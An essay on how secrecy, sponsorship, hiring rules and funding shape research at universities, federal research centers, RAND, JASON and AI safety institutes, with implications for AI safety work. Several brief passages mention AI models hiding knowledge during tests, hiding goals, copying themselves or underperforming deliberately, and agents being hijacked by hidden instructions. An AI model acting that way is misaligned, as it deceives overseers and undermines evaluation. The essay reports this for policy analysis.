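Universities had to decide whether to do secret research. In the late 1960s MIT ran two large laboratories, Lincoln Laboratory and the Instrumentation Laboratory, mainly on military money. At the Instrumentation Laboratory, Charles Stark Draper's engineers designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Poseidon nuclear missile. As opposition to the Vietnam War grew, students and some professors objected both to the weapons work and to secret research at a university.

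In 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, asked a panel of faculty, students and laboratory staff to review the two laboratories. The panel wanted MIT to keep them, but to move them toward civilian problems and reduce their classified work. This would have widened their agendas, but there weren't enough sponsors for the civilian work.

In 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. It became an independent nonprofit in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which was several miles from campus, next to an Air Force base, and did more research and less development of specific weapons. Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, also in 1970, after similar protests.

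The separation made MIT's campus more open, but it didn't stop the research the protesters objected to. The Draper laboratory went on to design guidance for the Navy's Trident missiles. MIT's professors and students lost most of the influence they might have had over what the laboratory studied.

A different dispute began in 1976, when a Defense Department advisory board recommended tighter control over the export of technical knowledge. Officials started to consider limits on unclassified university research as well. According to LSUHSC, Louisiana State University's medical campus in New Orleans, the presidents of several leading universities replied that the government should classify anything it really needed to protect. A university that values openness can turn down a classified project or send it off campus before it starts, but a vague restriction might catch a student halfway through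 a thesis.

NSDD-189 gave the presidents most of what they wanted. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a comment in a physics magazine, called it a milestone but warned that its success would depend on how officials applied it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* was more skeptical and found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive does allow restrictions that Congress writes into law, such as export controls.

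This clear line between open and secret work makes some AI safety questions harder to study, because they fall on both sides of it and few people can work on both. Suppose a professor finds that a model hides its knowledge of chemistry during tests, and wants to know whether it also hides knowledge of nuclear weapons. The professor could publish the first result, but would need a cleared partner for the second and probably couldn't see all the data.

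### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI companies have recently had to make similar choices about their own research. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described the attacks openly, including one that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. None of the attacks affected systems in use.

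Openness let other people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify. Anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. Smaller improvements are harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing.

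On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. They judge that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

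The NSA had already asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to a New York Times account summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had put such work on hold in October, that Google's had almost stopped in November and that OpenAI had paused too.

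The NSA is also considering permanent rules, according to the same report. People in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, and the agency would see significant findings first. These rules may give the NSA a large say over research that the companies started themselves and the agency did not have to fund.

The agency has a serious reason for concern. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, VandeHei reports. The companies haven't broken encryption themselves, but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

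The research is also a form of AI safety testing, because the companies test their models' code-breaking abilities before releasing them to find out what the models can do. A company that stopped these tests altogether would know less about how dangerous its next model was.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose and welcomes cooperation with security agencies, but she argues against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause might stop defenders without stopping anyone else. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial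 interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

The history of public-key cryptography supports her, since outsiders needed only a few years to find what GCHQ had hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third group could do the same. But the wartime patent orders show that secrets can last for several years, and even one year would help organizations replacing vulnerable systems.

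A pause is harder to justify for research on the replacements. Many post-quantum systems rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Goldwasser points out that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system in use, but people should want results like this before they move the whole internet to new standards. If the NSA's restrictions covered this work too, a flaw in the replacements might stay hidden until after everyone had switched.

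Congress faced a similar problem when it wrote a peacetime law on patent secrecy in 1951. The law limited each secrecy order to one year unless an agency renewed it, and it gave inventors a right of appeal. VandeHei's account of the NSA's request to the AI companies mentions neither a time limit nor an appeal.

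## Who can be hired and what they are trained to do

Researchers need a security clearance to do secret research, and normally only US citizens can get one. Most people who earn AI doctorates in the United States aren't citizens, so defense centers recruit from a minority of the field and compete with companies that pay much more.

### Citizenship and clearances

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a Navy-sponsored UARC, hires people to work on some of the problems alignment researchers care about. One APL job advertisement lists research on increasing alignment between humans and AI agents among its preferred experience. Applicants must be able to get an interim Secret clearance by their first day and a Top Secret clearance later, so they must be US citizens. Another advertisement, *AI Assurance Engineer*, is for a job testing AI systems and also requires citizenship and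 eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, so neither job is open to foreign researchers, however strong their published work.

AI Forge pays for open research, so its rules are looser, but they still treat people differently according to their status.

| Status | Role in an AI Forge project | Eligible for the two APL posts? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Can lead | Yes, if they can get the clearance |
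| Permanent resident | Can lead, with extra approval | No |
| Worker on an H-1B visa | Can be technical lead but not project leader, with extra approval | No |
| Foreign student or postdoctoral researcher without permanent residency | Can take part but not lead, with extra approval | No |

To get the extra approval, each foreign participant must submit a written justification, a government form and two identity documents. According to GovSignals, participants must have the approval before they take part in the pitch phase. The program has relaxed its position somewhat since June, when DARPA expected to limit all key research staff to citizens and permanent residents.

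A foreign researcher can therefore do most of the work on a project but has less say in choosing its topic. Only a project's leader or co-leaders may present it on Pitch Day. A postdoctoral researcher on a visa who had a new idea for detecting deception would have to persuade an eligible professor to adopt it, and the university would then have to choose that professor's proposal as its single entry.

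The rule affects a large part of the field. US universities awarded 295 doctorates in AI in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. Temporary visa holders earned 190 of them (64%), and citizens and permanent residents earned 97. In nuclear engineering, another field where the government needs cleared specialists, temporary visa holders earned 50 of 157 doctorates (32%).

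If defense centers hired 20 of those 97 AI graduates, they would take 7% of the year's total but about a fifth of the people who could lead an AI Forge project. This comparison overstates the shortage, because many AI researchers have degrees in general computer science, where the center counted another 655 citizens and permanent residents. But permanent residents can't normally get clearances, so the pool for secret work is smaller than these figures. *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a finding by White House economists that noncitizens, including permanent residents, earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022.

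Graduates over the next few years will probably look similar. In 2025, about two-thirds of computer science doctoral students whose residency was known were nonresidents, according to a Computing Research Association survey that includes a few Canadian departments.

Citizenship limits mainly affect people in their first years of research, when they are choosing a specialty. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2025) found that 73% of people who earned science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023. Some of them will have become permanent residents or citizens. An older estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, but some of those workers will also have become eligible in this way.

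A new visa rule could shrink the open part of the field. Student visas used to last as long as the degree, but in 2026 the Department of Homeland Security limited them to a fixed four-year term, which is shorter than a typical doctorate. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) reports that 78% of institutions expect fewer international applications as a result. If those institutions are right, defense centers could gain a larger share of US AI safety research without hiring anyone, because universities would have fewer students.

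### Pay

On 6 March 2026, Johns Hopkins APL and Anthropic both had new advertisements for AI researchers on job boards. APL's *2026 PhD Graduate* (2026) was for people finishing a doctorate, and its *Senior Artificial Intelligence Researcher* (2026) was for experienced researchers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) was for work on understanding and steering powerful AI systems. On civil service hiring, *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares typical entry-level offers for AI and data science jobs.

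| Employer | Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Entry-level AI or data science | $55,000 |
| Mid-tier private technology firm | Entry-level AI or data science | $145,000 |
| APL | New PhD in AI research | $105,000–245,000 |
| APL | Senior AI researcher | $105,000–290,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 |

The top of APL's senior range is $60,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's. FFRDCs are also exempt from many federal pay limits, so their salaries are probably closer to APL's than to the civil service's. The federal figure is for an entry-level recruit, and someone with a doctorate would normally start at a higher grade. But the government can't close the gap by promoting people faster. One recruiter told RAND that their company pays software engineers more than even the most senior civil servants can legally earn.

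A researcher who mainly wants to work on alignment has little financial reason to choose a defense center, and an AI company can also offer access to the internals of its models. A center is more attractive to someone who wants to work on national security or needs secret data. APL's advertisement for new PhDs describes the team's job as closing the gap between frontier models and what its sponsors expect of them. People who find that job appealing are probably more likely to study the sponsor's questions by choice, so a center may not need to redirect them.

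Sponsors have also been losing staff. The Defense Department's civilian workforce fell by about 78,000, or 9.9%, in 2025, according to GAO figures reported by Inside Government Contracts. That total covers every kind of job, so it doesn't show how many AI specialists left. But a center can't start a sponsored project until someone at an agency describes and justifies the work. If an office loses the only person who understands how AI agents fail, it may never request research on the problem.

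### Student posts, scholarships and fellowships

Students can enter defense research through a UARC, since education is part of its mission. At ARLIS in Maryland, for example, summer interns work in teams on problems from defense and intelligence offices, and they learn early what those offices consider a useful answer.

Other students owe the government work in return for a scholarship. The Defense Department's SMART program pays tuition and a stipend to science and engineering students, who then work for the department for roughly a year for each year of support. CyberCorps, run by NSF, offers cybersecurity students similar terms and a wider choice of government employers. Graduates who don't complete the service generally have to repay the money. This gives students a good reason to learn skills that agencies want, but agencies also need to have openings. In 2025 the Defense Department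 hired about 34,000 civilians, some 59,000 fewer than its historical average.

AI safety fellowships such as MATS, which relies heavily on philanthropic money, pair each fellow with an experienced researcher for a few months. Many of the mentors work at AI companies or safety nonprofits. Fellows don't owe anyone a period of service, but they usually start with a question that interests their mentor, so the training also influences what they study.

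A researcher's first job also affects which skills they develop. When the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs FFRDCs, advertised for an AI Assurance Researcher, the duties included writing guidance on how to test military AI and interviewing program offices about their AI work. Someone who did this for three years would become good at assurance and learn how agencies buy and use AI, but would get less practice at finding out why training gives a model the wrong goals.

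Few new computing PhDs from US universities go directly into government. Among 2025 graduates whose first jobs are known, 61.7% went into industry, 32.2% into academia and 2.9% (44 people) into government, according to the Computing Research Association. The survey has no separate category for FFRDCs or UARCs, and it doesn't sort graduates by who paid for their training. Physics after the Second World War shows what can happen when a mission agency pays to train much of a field.

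### The boom and collapse in American physics

Physicists left the war with enormous prestige, and officials began to treat them as a strategic resource. Henry Smyth of the Atomic Energy Commission called scientific manpower a "war commodity" that the country should stockpile. In a lecture at MIT, the historian David Kaiser (2020) said that the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined.

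Much of the later growth followed a misleading statistic. In the 1950s two Soviet émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, studied Soviet technical education with secret CIA funding. Both warned against simple comparisons, but officials and journalists used DeWitt's tables to claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates in engineering and applied science as the United States. That category included agriculture and health but left out physics, chemistry and mathematics. When Kaiser removed the first two fields and added the other three, the gap almost disappeared.

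After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the physicist Isidor Rabi urged President Eisenhower to use the launch as a reason to close the "manpower gap". Within a year, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided $1 billion, or about $9 billion in 2020 money. In four years, the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships and subsidized half a million undergraduates, all in fields that Congress considered relevant to defense.

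The supply of physicists also began to influence the research. *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the slides for Kaiser's lecture, quotes a 1951 AEC memo that used the number of physicists who wanted to use particle accelerators to calculate how many to build. At five physicists for each machine, 100 physicists would justify 20 accelerators. Three years earlier, the commission's scientific advisers had said that one accelerator of a new type was enough, but the commission built two to protect physicists' morale.

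In 1953, 75% of the physicists who had completed doctorates with support from the Atomic Energy Commission took jobs with it. Some had probably sought its funding because they already wanted to work there, so the funding can't account for all of these hires.

The boom ended quickly. Students lost their exemption from the Vietnam draft, budgets shrank, and protesters opposed the Pentagon's role on campus. The Pentagon's auditors concluded in 1969 that paying for open-ended physics had been a poor investment. Records from the American Institute of Physics' job placement service show how this affected graduates.

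| Year | Students looking for jobs | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

By 1971 there were about 20 students for each job. The service covered companies and government laboratories as well as universities, so graduates couldn't easily avoid the collapse of the job market by leaving academia.

The huge growth in numbers did not bring in a wider range of people. Women's share of physics bachelor's degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to 4% in the 1950s. In 1953 the Naval Academy advertised a physics post open only to white male citizens.

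### Class size and the questions students learned to ask

Kaiser argues that the boom changed what physicists thought was worth asking. In the 1930s, American courses on quantum mechanics included its philosophical puzzles, such as whether a particle has a definite position before anybody measures it. Students at Caltech recorded their oral exam questions in notebooks for later students. In the early 1950s, some complained that they had studied the paradoxes in the old notebooks for nothing, because the examiners wanted only standard calculations.

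To find out why, Kaiser collected lecture notes from graduate courses taught in the mid-1950s and looked up each course's enrollment. The courses that spent more time on interpretation averaged about 13 students and devoted 12.8% of their material to it, while the more practical courses averaged 39 students and devoted 2.6%. A professor can discuss a paradox with a dozen students and read their essays, but with 40 students it is much easier to grade calculations.

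This comparison alone might only mean that philosophical teachers put students off. However, many departments had begun to require the course, so students often couldn't avoid it. Kaiser also found the same pattern in other evidence:

- In Britain and Canada, where enrollments grew in a similar way, textbooks resembled American ones. In Western Europe, where they didn't, textbooks kept long sections on philosophy.
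- In American graduate textbooks, about 10% of problems asked for an answer in words during the boom. In books published soon after the collapse, the share reached almost 50%.
- Stanford used a true-or-false general exam for nearly 20 years. After enrollment fell by more than half, essay questions made up 40% of the exam.

He also tested other explanations. Physicists hadn't solved the puzzles, and some abroad were still working on them. Several veterans of wartime weapons projects went back to teaching the subject philosophically, so war work hadn't made everyone practical. The style of a department's course also didn't predict where its students found jobs.

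This is good evidence that class size affected teaching, but weaker evidence that it affected research. One case at Berkeley connects the two. In the mid-1950s the physics department refused to promote Roland Good, who studied the foundations of quantum theory. In its report, the department complained that his work could not "readily be used for Ph.D. theses" and that it had a very large number of students to supervise.

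### How far the parallel with AI holds

AI has had a similar boom. Among 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 50.6% in five years, and AI and machine learning were the most common specialties. The boom may have peaked, since the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new enrollment fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates.

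The fall in new doctoral students doesn't yet look like the physics collapse. Only 11 of the 1,515 new PhDs whose outcomes are known were unemployed, and international applications for doctoral places nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Physics depended on defense agencies for nearly all of its academic research money, whereas most new computing PhDs go to companies, so a cut in defense spending would hurt AI research less than it hurt physics. A crash in the AI industry might do more damage, including to AI safety, because companies employ so many of the researchers.

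Kaiser's point about teaching applies to some alignment questions better than others. A professor with a large class can easily ask students to make a model more accurate on a fixed test, but it is harder to assign and grade a question such as what it would mean for a model to have a goal. Many other alignment problems make good exercises. For example, an instructor could train a small model to hide a goal and ask each student to find it. Rapid growth is therefore more likely to displace conceptual work than alignment research as a whole.

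Private funders face this pressure too. A philanthropic program that tried to train 1,000 alignment researchers in a year would need projects that beginners could finish and mentors could check. AI Forge's 12-month awards, which end in a demonstration, favor similar projects. A government that wanted to protect research on questions that take longer to answer could pay for small classes and longer fellowships, even if it trained fewer people.

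Physics also offers some reassurance, because physicists returned to the questions they had neglected. In 1972, for example, Stanford started an informal seminar on speculations in physics. But physicists returned to these questions only after a collapse that ended many young physicists' careers.

### The case for training people at the centers

Supporters of the centers can argue that without them the government would have hardly any AI experts. APL's salaries are below Anthropic's but well above what an agency can offer most recruits. FFRDCs also offer stability. Federal rules encourage long contracts partly to attract good staff, and Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. An expert who stays for 15 years can remember why an earlier test failed, which helps an agency whose own officials change jobs every few years.

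The benefits also reach people who never work for the sponsor. In 1953, during the defense-funded boom, industry for the first time hired more new physics PhDs than universities did. Companies could draw on a workforce the government had helped train. AI Forge could have a similar effect, since it funds foreign students as well as citizens and doesn't require them to work for the government afterward.

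Hiring can still displace other research. If APL hires someone who would have studied deceptive models at a university, the field gains knowledge of the Navy's problems but may lose work on deception.

People who leave a center also take its way of thinking with them. Digital Equipment Corporation put Steven Lipner, a former MITRE researcher, in charge of its secure computing project. He had expertise the company would have had trouble finding elsewhere, and he brought with him the military's idea of what made a computer secure.

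## How independent the centers are from their sponsors

Lipner brought the military's idea of security to a private company without being ordered to. A center's independence is hard to judge from outside because sponsors rarely need to pressure staff who already think like them. "Independence" can also mean several different freedoms.

Suppose an agency wants to buy an AI assistant and asks a center to test it. The center is commercially independent if it gains nothing from the sale. It is independent in its reporting if it can tell the agency, and ideally the public, that the assistant misleads its users. It is independent in choosing questions if it can look for deception even when the agency asked only about speed and accuracy.

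### What the acquisition code protects

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* protects commercial independence well, reporting weakly and the choice of questions hardly at all.

| Kind of independence | What the code requires of an FFRDC | What the sponsor still controls |
|---|---|---|
| From commercial interests | It must have no organizational conflicts of interest and may not compete with companies for federal contracts | How strictly to police conflicts |
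| In reporting findings | It must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence | Whether to renew the agreement and, at defense centers, what to release |
| In choosing questions | Its work must fit its mission or special competency | The mission, and which projects to approve |

The code directs agencies to share research results with the private sector, subject to security rules, but gives a center no right of its own to publish. Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor must assess whether the center has stayed objective and independent, so the agency that receives any unwelcome findings also judges the center's independence.

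Universities and nonprofits with ordinary research contracts faced a more explicit limit. If the contract set a period of work but no precise result, they needed an official's approval to change "the phenomenon under study". For example, a team hired to study why a model gives wrong answers would have needed approval to switch to studying whether and why it hides answers it knows are correct. The *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, omits the clause requiring this approval, though an agency could still put it in a contract.

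MITRE considers the ban on competing the defining feature of an FFRDC, because a center that sells nothing has no product to favor. The ban can also widen what a center studies. An AI company might let a center examine its model's internals if it knew the center would never build a rival.

### Conflict-of-interest checks

The Defense Department used to leave safeguards against conflicts of interest largely to individual sponsors. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) found that MITRE's agreement with the department contained only a promise to avoid conflicts, while the company running the Navy's study center required an annual statement from every employee. In fiscal 1993, 141 trustees of the centers had affiliations with 447 companies, and 51 of those affiliations were with the department's 100 largest contractors.

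By 2019 the checks were much more detailed. GAO's *Federal Research*, published that December, found that all five of the department's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies containing key elements of the defense rules. The Institute for Defense Analyses screens staff at the start of each project and can waive holdings of less than $15,000 in a single company. A RAND employee who inherited shares that posed a potential conflict sold them. At the Navy's center, staff who skip ethics training can't fill in their time cards, so they don't get paid.

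These checks would be especially useful in AI assurance, since researchers who leave AI companies often keep shares worth far more than $15,000. GAO reviewed policies and interviewed the centers' representatives, but it didn't test whether any study was biased. The policies treat a researcher's shares as a possible conflict of interest, but not the center's need for another contract from the agency it advises.

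Sponsors grade the centers' work, which could make the centers less independent. The Air Force asks the offices that commission RAND studies to rate each project's value from 1 to 10. A study that recommended canceling an office's favorite program might be correct and still get a low score. For a comprehensive review in 2015, the Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 RAND projects as evidence of the center's value, and an official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples.

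The department kept no record of which of the centers' recommendations it followed or ignored. RAND's Air Force center began tracking its own recommendations in 2015, partly to demonstrate its value. But if sponsors used such a record to grade centers, they might reward advice that is easy to accept.

### Too little oversight or too much

Later audits found that the departments' central offices didn't always know how well their centers were performing. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) examined the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which oversees all ten defense FFRDCs. Each center's sponsor assesses it every year, but the rules didn't require the sponsor to share that assessment with the office, so the office was guaranteed to receive performance information only in the comprehensive reviews, which can be five years apart. In June 2025 the department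 was still revising its policy.

GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) found gaps in coordination and feedback at the Department of Homeland Security. Five parts of the department have their own research budgets and didn't have to tell the science directorate what they were funding, so two offices could unknowingly pay for similar work. Response rates to surveys of the centers' users ranged from 43% to 100%, and officials hadn't checked whether the people who didn't reply held different views. GAO made eight recommendations, and its records still list all of them as open.

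GAO was looking for waste and poor performance, not assessing independence, and its remedies could conflict with independence. Two centers that test the same AI model for deception are duplicating work, but if their results disagree, officials learn that at least one of the tests is unreliable. A review of overlap should allow this kind of duplication.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had made a more basic criticism in the 1990s. Its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Federally Funded Research* (England, 1997) accepted that the centers did good work but argued that private firms could do much of it. Some sponsors justified keeping a center by citing its long relationship with them, which no rival could match. The Army treated whatever it assigned its RAND center each year as core work. One Pentagon office sponsored two centers while also overseeing the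 whole program.

The task force wanted to limit each center to specific research needs that nobody else could meet, and to open the rest of the work to competition. This might have saved money and brought in newer technology, but it would also have made it harder for a center to take up a problem its sponsor hadn't foreseen. A center from the 1980s can work on AI safety today because of the broad mission statements that England criticized.

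The department's senior users of FFRDC work objected so strongly that the board attached their response to the report. Some of the report's supporters also had money at stake. SAIC, a large contractor, had tried to buy the Aerospace Corporation, which runs an Air Force FFRDC, but the Pentagon blocked the sale. Industry officials told Washington Technology (1997) that the recommendations could help the deal go through.

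Critics of the Energy Department have the opposite complaint. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, accused the department of using hundreds of site-office employees to regulate research by proxy. The think tanks argued that officials were approving and double-checking decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers.

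The department had reasons to watch Los Alamos closely. In 2004, mishandled classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student shut the laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. A secure laboratory needs strict rules on laser safety and classified information, but it can have them without officials choosing its experiments.

Some critics want to return to the original arrangement, in which the government sets the overall direction and the laboratory decides how to pursue it. That would make the laboratories more efficient and probably more inventive, but it would not protect them from agenda capture, since the government would still choose the problems.

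### When a sponsor dislikes the findings

The Arroyo Center, the Army's study center at RAND, spent 18 months researching the planning for postwar Iraq. In 2005 it gave the Army a secret report and an unclassified version that RAND hoped to publish. The study criticized the White House, the Pentagon and other agencies as well as the Army, and the Army didn't release it, Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times in February 2008. An Army spokesman said the study lacked the perspective the service needed for future planning.

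RAND published a book on the subject, *After Saddam*, later in 2008. The researchers had been free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and deliver it to their sponsor, but the public waited about three years to see it. A similar delay could make an AI safety finding useless, because companies might have replaced the model it concerned several times by then.

The Army kept using the Arroyo Center after one unpopular study, which is some evidence that long agreements protect researchers. But the case became public because someone told a reporter. Studies that a sponsor quietly shelved, or that a center softened in advance, would be much harder to find.

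Congress once banned federal funding for research on a particular question. In 1958 RAND published *Strategic Surrender*, Paul Kecskemeti's history of how countries had surrendered in the Second World War. After press reports suggested that the government was paying people to plan an American surrender, the Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid federal spending on such plans, and the ban became law. Kecskemeti's book contained no such plan, but the ban stopped every center from using federal money to study one. Research on what to do if an AI system escaped human control could be misread in the same way, because preparing for that outcome can look like accepting it.

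### When a sponsor stops paying

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government since about 1960, often on secret problems. It isn't an FFRDC, though MITRE managed its contract. JASON has unusual control over its membership. In 2002 DARPA stopped funding the group after it refused to admit people the agency had chosen, and another Pentagon office took over the funding.

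JASON has also given the Pentagon unwelcome advice. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) notes that the group pushed for a ban on nuclear tests. In a 2017 study of AI, JASON gave an early statement of the AI assurance problem, warning that engineers had no established way to verify and validate deep learning systems.

In spring 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its agreement with JASON. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the decision became public when a congressman asked about it at a hearing. The Pentagon said it no longer needed the advice, according to International Business Times' *Will Jason Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics Contract*. Gizmodo's *Secretive Group of Elite Scientists Saved From Pentagon Budget Cuts* adds that military leaders presented the cancellation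 as a way to save money. None of these accounts shows that a particular finding provoked the decision.

Other agencies still wanted JASON's studies but relied on the Pentagon's contract to get them. JASON's vice chair, Ellen Williams, warned that the group might effectively disband after its spring meeting. Leone (2019) reports in *NNSA to Keep JASON on Life Support Through January* that, days before the contract ran out, the nuclear weapons agency NNSA announced plans to support the group until the end of January 2020.

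That December, JASON completed a study of research security for the National Science Foundation that urged the government to keep the policy of openness in NSDD-189. If no other agency had stepped in after the Pentagon withdrew, the study probably would not have happened. Having a second customer therefore protected JASON's work better than any rule about objectivity. An FFRDC would find it harder to take on a second customer, because its primary sponsor must approve work for other agencies.

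A center's contract can also put its work at risk even when the sponsor likes that work. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program (CVE), which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security had traditionally funded the program one year at a time.

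On the day of the deadline, CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, used an option to extend the $57.8 million contract by 11 months. It called the CVE program invaluable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. MITRE had already laid off 440 people that year, partly because of federal budget cuts, according to CPO Magazine.

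Some of the program's board members responded by starting a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to keep it stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Set to Expire* (2025). They were concerned that security teams around the world depended on one agency renewing the program's funding, not that anyone was interfering with the list. A public list of failures in AI models would have the same weakness if one center maintained it for one sponsor.

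### RAND's philanthropic money

Besides running three defense FFRDCs, RAND does research for other clients and donors, which gives it a source of money that most centers lack. This outside work made up about 32% of RAND's total effort in the mid-1990s, according to GAO. The acquisition code allows it because the ban on competing covers the FFRDC but not the rest of its parent organization.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, according to a Politico investigation by Brendan Bordelon that December. RAND staff also helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, including its requirement that companies report on their most powerful models.

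Critics argued that one donor had too much influence over AI policy. They believed the donor's interest in catastrophic risks was drawing attention away from harms AI already caused, such as discrimination, and that the new rules could favor leading AI companies over smaller ones. They also pointed to personal ties, including that of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. He left the post in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

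The same month, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans for the new AI Safety Institute. They had learned that NIST intended to fund outside research but had seen no public competition for the money. They also wrote that AI safety findings were often self-referential and hadn't faced enough criticism from outside experts. Politico reported that a planned partnership with RAND was a particular concern, though the letter didn't name RAND. NIST replied that it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process.

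RAND confirmed that its staff had worked on the order and said that it exists to share research and expertise with policymakers. It states in its reports that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. An experiment it published in January 2024 gives that claim some support. Teams planned a biological attack with or without the help of an AI model, and the plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. The result applied only to the models of 2023, but a funder worried about AI and bioweapons is unlikely to have wanted it.

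RAND's assurance applies to its findings, but the critics' strongest point was that funding affects which questions it studies. A donor who pays for work on catastrophic risk will get more of it, even if every researcher is honest. The acquisition code doesn't address the choice of questions either. Still, the donor's money probably widened RAND's own agenda, because it paid for AI research that no military office had to request. It is harder to tell whether the money narrowed the wider policy debate, since nobody knows what officials would have read instead.

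The lawmakers' demand for open competition was reasonable, and a competition would also have helped NIST show why it had chosen a particular partner. Another option is to separate the two kinds of work more fully, as MITRE did in 1996 when it moved its commercial and other non-FFRDC work into a new corporation with its own board. The two corporations couldn't subcontract work to each other. This reduced the risk of conflicts, but it also stopped staff from taking what they learned in one organization to the other. RAND's arrangement makes it easier for a military analyst and an AI safety researcher to learn from each other.

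### New governments and renamed institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. By mid-2025 new governments had removed "safety" from both names, but the effects on research differed.

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

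In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute mostly published tests of models' dangerous abilities, software for running such tests, and early work on safety cases. After the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it kept testing models and published more on questions close to alignment, including whether models can copy themselves without permission and whether they deliberately underperform in tests. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million. It also continued its work on society, including a study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

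The US institute changed more. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. NIST dropped safety and fairness from its consortium agreement before the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

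Before the change, the institute had drafted guidance on preventing misuse of AI models. It and its British counterpart had also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological, cyber and software abilities before or around their release. In January 2025 it published work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

CAISI kept many of these methods and began using them to test Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which the old institute hadn't done in its published tests.

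This safety research was useful because many American companies use Chinese models, but the choice of subject followed the new government's priorities. A finding that an American model was easy to hijack would have been just as important to its users.

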